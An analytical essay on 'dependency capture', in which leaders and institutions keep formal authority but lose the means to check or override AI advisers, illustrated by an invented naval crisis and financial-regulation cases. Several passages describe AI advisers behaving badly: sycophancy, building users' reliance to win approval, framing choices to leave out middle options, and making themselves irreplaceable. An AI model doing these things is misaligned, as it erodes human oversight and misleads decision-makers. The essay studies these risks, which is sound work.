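# Dependency capture: how leaders can lose decision authority to AI advice in a crisis

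## What dependency capture is and the ideas it rests on

Dependency capture is a process in which a leader keeps the formal right to decide but loses the ability to go against an AI adviser's recommendations. It is one proposed way people could lose control to AI systems, and it doesn't require the AI to rebel or the law to change.

An invented case shows the stages. A prime minister takes office, and her staff start using an AI system to condense the overnight cables into a two-page morning briefing. For some months two officials also read the originals and mark what the system missed. They find little, and by the end of the year they have moved to other work. In her second year she also asks the system for options, such as what the government could do about a port strike, what each course would cost, and which is best. The options are good. Ministers notice that proposals go through faster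 when they start from the system's list, so the policy unit that used to write rival papers shrinks, and when its head retires nobody replaces him.

In the fourth year, a neighbouring state's coastguard boards a freighter in a disputed strait, and two undersea cables fail on the same night. The system estimates an 85 percent chance that these events are part of a single coordinated operation. It recommends closing the strait before the neighbour's convoy arrives in an hour. The prime minister has doubts, so she rings the defence minister, who is reading an assessment from the same system. She could refuse to sign the order, but then the convoy would sail through, and her only information about the consequences of that also comes from the system. She signs, still holding every legal power she had on her first day in office.

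### Formal and effective authority

Economists have described this gap in firms and human bureaucracies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because her own, less informed choice would probably be worse.

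In their model the superior finds out for herself which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before she subtracts the cost of her own research, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With probability E she knows enough to choose. Otherwise she accepts whatever he proposes, if he has learned enough to propose anything, because an expected gain of αB is better than nothing. Rubber-stamping is then rational for her, and real authority passes to him although no rule has changed. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) extends the argument to software, which can acquire real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the sign-off.

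Effective authority, the most important term for dependency capture, is the practical ability to judge, reject and replace a recommendation before acting. It is closely related to real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who signs a proposal unread has given up real authority over that project, even if she could have regained it by spending an afternoon reading. She has lost effective authority only if reading the proposal would not have helped or she had no time to read it. The prime minister could reject the recommendation in a limited sense, but she could not judge it, because every account of the night's events came from the system. She also could not replace it, because the people who might have drafted another plan had left.

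"Dependency capture" is not an established term, but several fields study parts of it. Human-factors researchers study how people monitor machines, computer scientists study overreliance on language models, and economists study delegation. Within AI safety, the closest concept is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions hand over their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to the definition above when it notes that dependence can weaken effective control without removing formal authority. It sensibly proposes testing whether people could still reverse the delegation in practice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, has a wider category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes the delegation of key decisions to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that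 control comes in degrees, and that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. The evidence on dependency capture therefore comes mostly from related subjects, and much of it concerns doctors, pilots and students rather than heads of government, who rarely take part in experiments.

### The vocabulary of reliance

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Mosier and colleagues described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition repeated in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because the prescribing software raised a false alarm. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something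 the machine did not flag, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested medical students for both. Omissions are probably harder for a leader to catch, because a briefing that leaves out the decisive fact gives her nothing to dispute.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has been reliable, as with the two officials who stopped reading the original cables. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for most of a head of government's day. Both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias, and simple practice did not remove the complacency. Automation bias also appeared in teams as well as individuals, and the review concluded that neither training nor instructions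 prevent it. That conclusion may be too strong. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, are more hopeful about what military education can do.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Kahn and her co-authors give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. So a leader who ignored the machine to avoid capture would sometimes do great harm. She needs appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a minister might accept nine forecasts and send back the tenth because it rests on a misread treaty.

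Loss of skill is a decline in the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who follows turn-by-turn directions for a year and can then no longer reconstruct the route alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that people who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but consider this loss tolerable because the skill is narrow and the calculator is reliable. Language models affect reasoning, writing and judgment all at once, and they are less reliable than calculators. The same paper distinguishes overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a standing habit of substituting the machine for one's own judgment. Dependency capture is closer to overdependence,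 in a leader who has the authority to commit a country.

### What a crisis changes

In ordinary times, a leader who depends on AI advice can still put off a decision, ask a university, or correct the policy next month. A crisis takes away most of these remedies, most obviously because there is less time.

Aghion and Tirole worked out what urgency does to a superior who can start investigating only once the proposal is on her desk. Each hour she waits, she gives up what the proposal would have earned in that hour. In return she gets some chance of finding a better course while it can still do some good. If one leaves out discounting, their condition for signing without any check comes to

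α/(1 − α) ≥ hT,

where h is the rate at which her inquiry would begin to turn up the answer and T is the time until the matter is closed. Suppose she thinks the adviser's proposals are worth 90 percent of the ideal on average, so that α is 0.9, and suppose h is one per hour. She should then sign at once unless the matter will stay open for more than nine hours. With α at 0.5 the limit is one hour. Aghion and Tirole's own example was a product with a short life on the market, but they say that other readings are possible, and a leader with an hour to act fits the mathematics well enough.

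Her situation fits the model's assumptions less well. The model assumes that even a badly chosen proposal is, on average, worth something, whereas closing a strait on a false alarm may be far worse than doing nothing. The high stakes give her reason to check the advice more, even as the shortage of time gives her reason to check it less. How she should resolve this depends on α, which she has estimated from advice on port strikes and budgets. Her track record with the adviser, meaning the advice she has seen succeed or fail, includes no crisis like this one. She is also unlikely to discover an error in her estimate in time. A bad revenue forecast shows up within months and costs some money, but a government may get no second attempt at a naval confrontation.

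### When deference becomes capture

Deference can still be sensible. A finance minister who cannot build a model of an epidemic is right to follow people who can, and the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model gains from rubber-stamping her subordinate's proposals. Capture begins when the leader could not detect a bad recommendation, or could not act on it if she did. Because this depends on the leader and her institutions rather than on the adviser's accuracy, a leader can be captured by a system that has not yet been wrong.

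Oberman argues that being free to ignore advice in each exchange doesn't make the whole relationship safe, because the share of advice a person follows can drift upward without feeling like a loss. His argument is a mathematical model with no data behind it, but the logic seems right on this point. The prime minister was as free to refuse in the fourth year as in the first, but how much she could know when she refused and what she could do next had changed.

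A better objection is that leaders have always depended on others in this way. Aghion and Tirole themselves remark that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Human advisers, though, tend to disagree with one another, and a leader can learn a good deal from their disagreements. If the foreign ministry, the defence staff and the prime minister's office all consult one AI system, the leader loses that source of information. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar worry about critical sectors in which many organisations buy the same AI and so share its weaknesses. Relying on AI differs from relying on human advisers in degree, and the size of the difference would depend on how many independent sources a government kept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not treat the outcome as inevitable, and lists fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed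 transitions among the things that make a system easier to interrupt.

As long as the advice is good, a captured leader may do very well. It can turn bad in three ways.

The simplest is honest error. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction. Language models do not reliably do this. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models can present fabricated content in the same fluent, confident prose as fact. Expertise gives only limited protection against such errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggested rating was wrong. The AI was simulated and its error rate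 artificial, so these figures do not carry over to clinics, let alone to cabinets. Still, the radiologists could examine the image themselves, while the prime minister had nothing comparable to look at.

Language models can also lean toward what their users already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which such agreement discourages critical evaluation. Suppose the prime minister had long suspected the neighbour of planning something in the strait, and her questions to the system over four years had made this plain. An assessment that confirms her suspicion will look to her like a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own. She will also see less reason to check it than if the system had contradicted her.

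The adviser may also serve aims other than the leader's. A scheming machine or a hostile power could cause this, but so could an ordinary commercial arrangement. Park points out that the company that trains a commercial model sets values the customer can neither see nor renegotiate. He compared versions of one open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download) from before and after its developer's alignment training, the stage that fits a model to chosen values such as safety and honesty. After that training, the model was substantially less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. His scenarios were simple two-way business choices. Some of that rigidity is also a safety feature that a government might welcome. But a leader cannot correct for the vendor's preferences if she cannot tell them apart from her adviser's judgment.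 Oberman's model adds a less obvious case, in which an adviser rewarded for the user's approval does best by building up the user's reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough.

### A record in the making

Dependency capture would be mostly an academic concern if AI advice on public affairs were poor. Until recently, that advice was worse than the best human advice. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting competitions, said that people still outperformed AI models, and cited projections that the models would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the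 future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. The questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang estimates he spent less than 150 hours on the winning bot.

One cup provides limited evidence. Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that a four-month contest does not test forecasts over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms and published while the cup was still running, likened such tournaments to exhibition matches. It also reports a stronger result from July, when the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents performed statistically indistinguishably from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

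For a leader in a hurry, speed may count as much as accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a team of top human forecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the AI firm FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Governments have begun to buy from such firms. Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

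Unlike most questions in the cup, the prime minister's question about the strait was conditional. She needed to know what the neighbour would do if she closed the strait, compared with what it would do if she did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still fell short of the top human forecasters. A government could thus watch an AI adviser get hundreds of ordinary forecasts right and learn rather little about how far to trust it on the conditional forecast the government most needs.

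## How a record of good advice leads a leader to stop checking

The two officials who compared the prime minister's morning briefing with the original cables found few discrepancies, and the government had other uses for their time. Moving them to other work looked like good management, and it may well have been. A small model shows why, and how repeating the same reasoning for four years can leave a leader unable to check the most important recommendation. The numbers in the model are illustrations, not estimates.

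### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss if the leader acts on a wrong one, d the share of errors that a check catches, and c the cost of checking. If a caught error costs nothing, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

She does not know p, so she has to estimate it from the adviser's track record. Suppose she starts out regarding every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n successes and no failures, her expected failure rate is

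1/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century while working out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After eight good recommendations, the leader puts the chance that the next one fails at one in ten, and after 98, at one in a hundred.

If L is 100, d is 0.8 and c is 1, a check is worthwhile as long as p is above 1/80, or 1.25 percent. After 78 successes, her estimate of p has fallen to exactly 1/80, and checking is no longer worthwhile. At one recommendation per working day, that takes less than four months.

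The figure of 78 depends heavily on what she believed at the start. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a more flexible version of the rule, in which a person's first opinion of an AI counts for as much as some number of observed cases, ten by default. With that default, a leader who initially expected half of the recommendations to fail would stop checking after 390 successes. If she expected one in twenty to fail, she would stop after 30.

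Real people also revise their opinions less smoothly than this. The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people saw an AI succeed or fail 7,200 times in all and rated their trust in it after each case. In 67.3 percent of cases the rating did not change, although people may have changed their minds slightly without changing their rating. A leader's confidence would therefore probably rise in jumps. This barely affects the argument, because she has to cross the threshold only once.

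A leader can stop checking AI advice without any psychological bias. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates how often a user should stop an AI agent to confirm its progress through a 16-step task, and the best number of stops falls sharply as each step becomes more reliable. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. A tiny difference in his skill at verifying can switch him from careful checking to none. In the paper's worked example, the AI gets the task right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. A slow worker who is poor at checking still does best for himself by accepting whatever the AI produces, although his institution would prefer that he did the task himself.

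That conflict of interest would exist in a prime minister's office too, since her officials would give up their evenings to check the advice, while the country would suffer from any errors. She could try to reward them for accuracy, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this gets more expensive as the AI improves. If an employer pays people by the number of correct final answers, the payment needed to keep them checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cutting that rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent raises the minimum payment tenfold. More elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy also become unaffordable as p approaches zero.

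Even on its own terms, the stopping rule is flawed because it uses only her average estimate of the failure rate. After 78 successes, her beliefs still imply a 37 percent chance that the true rate is above the 1.25 percent threshold. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) builds a similar model of office work and calculates how many clean results a person needs before she can be 95 percent confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. The number is roughly three divided by the threshold, or about 240 recommendations here, and someone must actually have checked them all.

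### Why mistakes disappear from the record

A leader can count the system's successes accurately only if she can recognise its failures, and often she cannot. Suppose that 5 percent of the system's recommendations are wrong, that checks catch 80 percent of these errors, and that 10 percent of the uncaught errors become apparent later, as when the system rules out a strike that then happens.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Staff check | Staff do not check |
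|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by a check | 40 | 0 |
| Revealed later | 1 | 5 |
| Errors the leader knows about | 41 (4.1%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Errors that got past her staff | 10 | 50 |

When the leader stops checking, the adviser's record seems to improve eightfold, even though the system has not changed and five times as many errors get through.

The better-looking record also seems to justify the decision to stop checking. At an error rate of 4.1 percent, a routine check is worth about 3.3 and costs 1. At the apparent rate of 0.5 percent, it seems to be worth only 0.4, less than it costs. So whatever ended the checking, perhaps a budget cut or a busy month, the leader soon has what looks like a good reason not to resume it. To correct for the hidden errors, she would need to know that only a tenth of all errors come to light, and she can learn that only by checking.

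This effect is weaker early in the relationship. While her staff are checking the advice, a system with a 5 percent error rate has only about a 4 percent chance of making 78 recommendations in a row without a visible mistake. Without checks, the chance is 68 percent. A government that checks carefully at first will therefore usually find out if an adviser is mediocre. It is more exposed to a good adviser that gets worse in its third year, after a software update or a change of government in a neighboring country, when nobody is checking anymore.

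Psychologists described the general problem before language models existed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, point out that an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Their formal model showed that people can gain and keep confidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. They also note that acting on a judgment can cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. If the prime minister closes the strait and the neighbour sends warships, the system's warning of a hostile operation will look correct, even if the ships came because of the closure.

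*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) simulates how people influence each other's reliance on AI. Its 400 artificial users learn whether an AI's answer is right only when they verify it. Otherwise, they form a vaguer and more favorable impression. When users could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made the habit seem normal, an index of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making verification visible reversed the effect. These results follow from Biswas's assumptions about social pressure, so they show what could happen in a cabinet, not how likely it is.

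### The same leader in a crisis

Suppose that on the night of the freighter, the AI's recommendation has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, acting on a wrong one would cause a loss of 10,000, and a check would cause a loss of 500 because the delay gives the convoy time to arrive. If the prime minister's staff still catch 80 percent of errors, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 1,600, so she should order one. If their skill has decayed until they catch only 10 percent, a check prevents an expected loss of 200, less than the 500 lost to delay, so she should sign without one. The same is true whenever they catch less than 25 percent of errors.

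Deferring is then the rational choice for her that night. Her mistake came earlier, when she weighed each morning's check only against the errors it might catch that day and ignored how checking kept her staff able to catch errors later. A leader with skilled staff comes out of the crisis ahead by 1,600 − 500 = 1,100 on average. Suppose the system's true error rate on routine questions is only 0.5 percent, so that each routine check costs 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. Preserving the skill for a single crisis would still justify about 1,800 such checks, or one a day for five years. If crises came much less often than every five years, letting the skill go might be the better choice.

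The calculation also assumes that a daily check is enough practice, and theorists disagree about this. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people keep their skill by diagnosing the machine's failures. A more reliable machine gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they have to do a larger share of the cases themselves, more than nine in ten for radiologists. A government that had to do nine-tenths of its analysis by hand would have little reason to buy the system. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, is more hopeful because he assumes that a genuine attempt to check the evidence teaches the same amount whether the machine was right or wrong. *The Institutional Window* accepts that its paradox would disappear in that case. But Trattner's theory, which he presents as untested, applies where the person later receives a correct explanation from an independent source. Medical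 trainees can often get one, but a government judging a foreign navy's intentions may have nobody to provide it.

Under both theories, people lose skill if they simply copy the answers, and Trattner cites an observational study that found this kind of loss in colonoscopy.

### Routine successes and rare events

The calculation for the crisis assumed the prime minister knew that the chance of error was 0.2. If she relies on the AI's track record instead, she will estimate it at 1/80. A check by fully skilled staff then seems worth 100, less than its cost of 500, so she signs without one even though her government could have caught the error. This is a reference-class error, in which someone estimates a risk from a group of cases to which the present case does not belong.

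Laplace's rule holds only if the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and a naval confrontation comes from a different one than port strikes and budgets did. If the prime minister treated crisis recommendations as a new class with no record, the rule would give a failure rate of one half, and the check would be worth 4,000. The right failure rate is probably between 1/80 and one half.

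Even a record from earlier crises can mislead, because an adversary may change its behaviour to defeat the system. If a foreign intelligence service learns which patterns the system classifies as a coordinated attack, it can avoid those patterns, or stage them to provoke an overreaction. It will pick the cases in which the system fails, and it has more to gain from doing so if it knows that the prime minister always follows the advice.

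There is some evidence that people carry over their trust in AI from tasks it does well to tasks it does badly. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was just beyond what the AI could do well. Consultants with the AI were faster than those without it but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo cautions that they may have understood the risk and cared little, since a mistake in an experiment has almost no consequences. Huang and colleagues cite other studies in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it was less accurate.

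Lijo also isolated the effect of a wrong estimate in a test with an AI as the reviewer. The reviewer checked nine figures in business briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo gave it an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The prime minister who uses 1/80 instead of 0.2 is wrong by a factor of 16. People may respond less mechanically than that reviewer, which was given explicit costs and tended to check everything or nothing.

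### Blame

Leaders also have to answer for their mistakes, and they may expect more blame for overruling good advice than for following bad advice. A prime minister who follows bad advice can point to an 85 percent estimate from a system that had served the country well. If she overrules good advice, the same estimate becomes the main evidence against her at the inquiry. The legal scholar Harry Surden made this argument about judges who use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) set out to test it in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

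The asymmetry would matter even to a leader who checked. Suppose wrongly overruling the system and wrongly following it would harm the country equally. She should then overrule it whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right. But if she expects to suffer three times as much for wrongly overruling it as for wrongly following it, she will wait until she is 75 percent sure it is wrong. Her staff will then find some errors that she does not act on, and finding those errors adds no value. If she acts on only half of the errors they find, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the crisis check is worth 800 instead of 1,600.

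The evidence for the asymmetry is mixed. Ozer and his co-authors asked representative samples of Americans about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9 percent more if an algorithm had recommended release than if he had decided alone, and about 6 percent more if he had overruled the algorithm. Both effects were small and did not appear in a further sample. Some respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm because they thought he had given up his own judgment. Following an algorithm may therefore protect an elected leader from blame less than Surden feared.

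Radiologists have more reason to worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a doctor who had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and half did when the AI had missed the bleed too. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells such software, puts the figure at 72.9 percent when the AI had found what the doctor missed. A prime minister who dismissed a correct warning of an attack would look more like this radiologist than like the judge, because the public would see that she had been shown a fact and ignored it. That is a guess, since no one in either experiment was judging a head of government.

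How leaders expect voters to react may matter more than how voters would really react. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from the algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges thought they would get less of the blame if they followed the recommendation. They may also just have found it informative. Publishing how often a system fails could help with either problem. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates.

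### Where the argument weakens

A leader could avoid the reference-class error by keeping separate records of the adviser's performance on routine questions and in crises. The crisis record would be almost empty, so she could see that the adviser has proved nothing there yet. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, reports that overseeing an AI costs less when people can tell where it is likely to fail. But crises are not always recognisable at first. The prime minister may hear about two failed cables in an ordinary briefing, under the rules for ordinary briefings. Separate records would not preserve her staff's skill either, because a government has too few crises to practise on.

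Visible errors would weaken the argument more. If 90 percent of uncaught mistakes came to light instead of 10 percent, the leader would see an error rate of 4.9 percent with checks and 4.5 percent without, which would create little illusion of progress. Revenue forecasts are close to this case because the true figure arrives within the year, but advice about what a neighbour would have done if the strait had stayed open can never be checked against the outcome. For work whose errors stay hidden, Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant known mistakes among the AI's answers and pay people a bonus for catching them. The incentive to check then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants, not how many the AI makes. They designed this for people who label data. A government using it would have to be very sure that nobody acted on a planted mistake, such as one about a foreign fleet.

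The adviser may also be better than people at handling crises. With the numbers used here, a check by fully skilled staff is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a wrong crisis recommendation falls below 6.25 percent. The model also overstates the value of human checks, because it assumes that checkers never reject good advice. Suppose they wrongly reject 15 percent of sound recommendations, and each such mistake also costs 10,000. The crisis check is then worth 400 instead of 1,600, and even a skilled government should defer. This is the strongest argument for deference, and it would apply to a leader who had kept every means of checking but chose not to use them. Such a leader would not be captured.

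She would still have to know that her adviser was that good. To be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one crisis in 16, she would need to see it handle 47 crises without a failure. No prime minister has been through 47 naval confrontations. Simulated crises could supply the number, but their value as evidence would depend on how closely they resembled real ones, which is the reference-class problem again.

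### What the evidence would have to show

Experiments could show that parts of the model are wrong. It predicts that people in laboratory experiments will check advice less as the adviser's record improves, and will keep checking less when the questions become harder. If they became careful again as soon as the stakes rose, the reference-class error would hardly matter. The model also predicts that officers in war games and other security experiments will accept a flawed recommendation more readily from a system with a good record on routine tasks than from one with no record. A general willingness to accept advice under pressure would not support this prediction, because it would not depend on the system's record.

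If the argument is right, institutions will drop rival analysts and fallback procedures because the advice has been good, and not only because money is short. Surveys cannot measure how often an adviser fails, but they should find officials who trust systems whose errors they rarely look for. Studies of people who use AI every day would need to show a decline in d, the ability to catch the system's mistakes. A decline in unaided skill would not be enough, because a doctor who becomes slower at reading scans without AI may still recognise a bad reading.

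Real crises are the hardest test of the model, which predicts that some people with full authority and real doubts will follow a machine because they cannot test what it told them. If people who had relied on a machine for years could regularly spot its errors in the few minutes a crisis allows, that would show that the model overstates how much skill they lose.

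## How institutions lose the means to decide without the AI

A prime minister who has stopped checking her AI adviser could start again right away if her government still had people to do the checking. Whether it does depends on many smaller decisions by officials in ministries with their own budgets and deadlines, and most of those decisions are sensible individually.

### Staff, records and deadlines

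The most obvious way for an institution to save money with AI is to cut staff. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, writes that with Project Maven, an American military system that analyses video, 20 people now do work that used to take 2,000. If a foreign ministry made the same cut and its system then failed, the remaining 20 could do about one percent of the work by hand, assuming they were as good at it as the people who left. The ministry might retrain some of the others to run the system, but as they learned to query it, they would slowly forget how to interpret a diplomatic cable from a hostile capital.

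An institution can begin to lose its human expertise before AI can do the work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers stop paying to train people for a task and young people stop learning it because they expect AI to take it over. A graduate may reasonably avoid naval intelligence if she thinks the job will vanish in five years. If enough graduates do the same, the government has too few applicants, which gives it another reason to buy the AI system.

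An institution's records also change when it relies on AI. A financial authority could train an AI on its rulebook, its past supervisory decisions and its accounts of how it resolved earlier crises, all of which people produced. Once the AI writes most of the analysis, the new files contain mostly its own output, and an official who wants to see how staff used to reason about a failing bank has to go back to older files. Procedures also come to depend on the software. According to LawAI, systems from the technology company Palantir combine databases from dozens of agencies in real time. An analyst without such a system would have to search each database separately, and might no longer have the passwords.

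An institution can also become dependent on AI because its staff can't work fast enough without it. LawAI reports that FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, runs 600 billion transactions a day through its algorithms. Checking them by hand would take about 21 million people, each reviewing one transaction per second for eight hours a day. A ministry faces a milder version of this problem. If its policy unit needs three days to write a paper and the system needs an hour, the unit is at first late only when something is urgent. Then the cabinet brings its meetings forward because the options are ready, other departments plan around the new dates, and the unit's papers always arrive too late to affect the decision, even if they are right.

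Competition makes it hard to slow down again. An article in Lawfare argues that a president without his own AI model would fall behind company bosses and even his own subordinates, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to feel the same pressure from rival states. But a country would also fall behind if it followed its AI system's advice into a needless naval war.

### The sensible option and the disastrous one

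Economists have worked through these steps in most detail for financial authorities. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) divide these authorities' work into microprudential and macroprudential regulation. Microprudential regulation covers day-to-day matters such as fraud, consumer protection and risk management, where data are plentiful, the rules change slowly and mistakes do little damage. Macroprudential regulation tries to prevent and contain crises in the financial system as a whole, where data are scarce, the objectives shift as politicians get involved, and a crisis can cost trillions of dollars. They expect AI to do very well at fraud and compliance, but worry about what its success there will lead to.

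As in the prime minister's office, staff stop reviewing the AI's advice once it has been right many times. Senior managers are pleased because it costs much less than people do, and they give it harder tasks. Its role can grow in small steps from writing compliance reports to handling a bank run, without anyone deciding that success at the first qualifies it for the second. An organisation can thus make the same reference-class error as the prime minister over several years.

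A proper test would also take a long time in finance. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. The prime minister needed to see 47 crises without a failure before she could trust her adviser in the next one, which would take a single country about 2,000 years. Pooling the records of all 38 OECD members would cut the wait to about 53 years if crises were alike. But Danielsson and Uthemann argue that every crisis is unique in its details, and that authorities usually learn which data mattered only afterwards, as they did with subprime mortgages in 2008.

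Danielsson and Uthemann suspect it is wishful thinking to expect that an authority can let the AI advise but never decide. The AI relies on an internal model of the financial system that its operators may be unable to interpret. When they ask it how to resolve a crisis, it may offer one course that looks sensible and one that looks disastrous, and they may then have to accept the sensible one. The AI can frame the choice this way without being dishonest. An adviser seeking a good outcome has a reason to leave out middling options in case somebody picks one, and human advisers do this too.

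Suppose a large bank is failing on a Sunday night, and the AI system gives the governor of the central bank two options, which are to sell the bank to a rival before the markets open or to face runs on four other banks. She can formally refuse the sale, but she has no third option. Sweden found one in 1992, when it separated failing banks' sound assets from their doubtful ones by creating a "good bank" and a "bad bank". A list of options compiled from earlier crises might not have included this one.

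According to Danielsson and Uthemann, people find such solutions because a severe crisis brings ministers, regulators, judges and bankers together. They have different training and aims, and they share information that was confidential or that nobody had written down. If they all arrive with briefings from one system, they will bring fewer views to the discussion.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the authority ends up unable to exercise control without the AI. They add that the AI in a sense optimises to become irreplaceable, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs. A payroll system, for example, becomes hard to replace because everyone builds on top of it, even though it doesn't optimise for anything.

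The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it on data. When it was revised in June 2024, the authorities seemed to use AI mostly for routine forecasting, basic text analysis and low-level data processing, so regulators had taken only the first steps toward dependence. The paper also describes the AI of its day as poor at intuition, nuance and extrapolation, which is less true of systems that now win forecasting contests. But better systems would deepen the dependence, because an authority would have even less reason to keep staff who could work without them.

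### What switching off would cost

Today, regulators can halt the market during a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices that trading algorithms cause or worsen. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that it may one day be impossible to turn off an AI that performs vital functions, though "too expensive" is probably more accurate than "impossible".

Let W be the value of the system's work per day, and f the share of that work that the staff could do without it. If officials suspect a fault that causes an expected loss of H per day, they should switch the system off when

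H > (1 − f)W.

If the staff can still do 80 percent of the work, it makes sense to switch the system off once the harm from the fault exceeds a fifth of W. If they can do only one percent, as in the foreign ministry with 20 people, the harm has to reach 99 percent of W, about five times as much. The government has to tolerate worse faults, even though the system is no more reliable, because its staff can do less of the work without it.

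Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, complaining in March 2026 that the Pentagon had found itself "dependent on this one provider", Anthropic, which he said wanted to bring its own policy preferences into an operation. Anthropic had refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. As a party to the dispute, Michael had reason to make the dependence sound alarming. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat, which would have forced many large companies to stop dealing with it. The Pentagon therefore still had a good deal of power over its supplier, although this doesn't show how well the Pentagon would work the day after losing the software.

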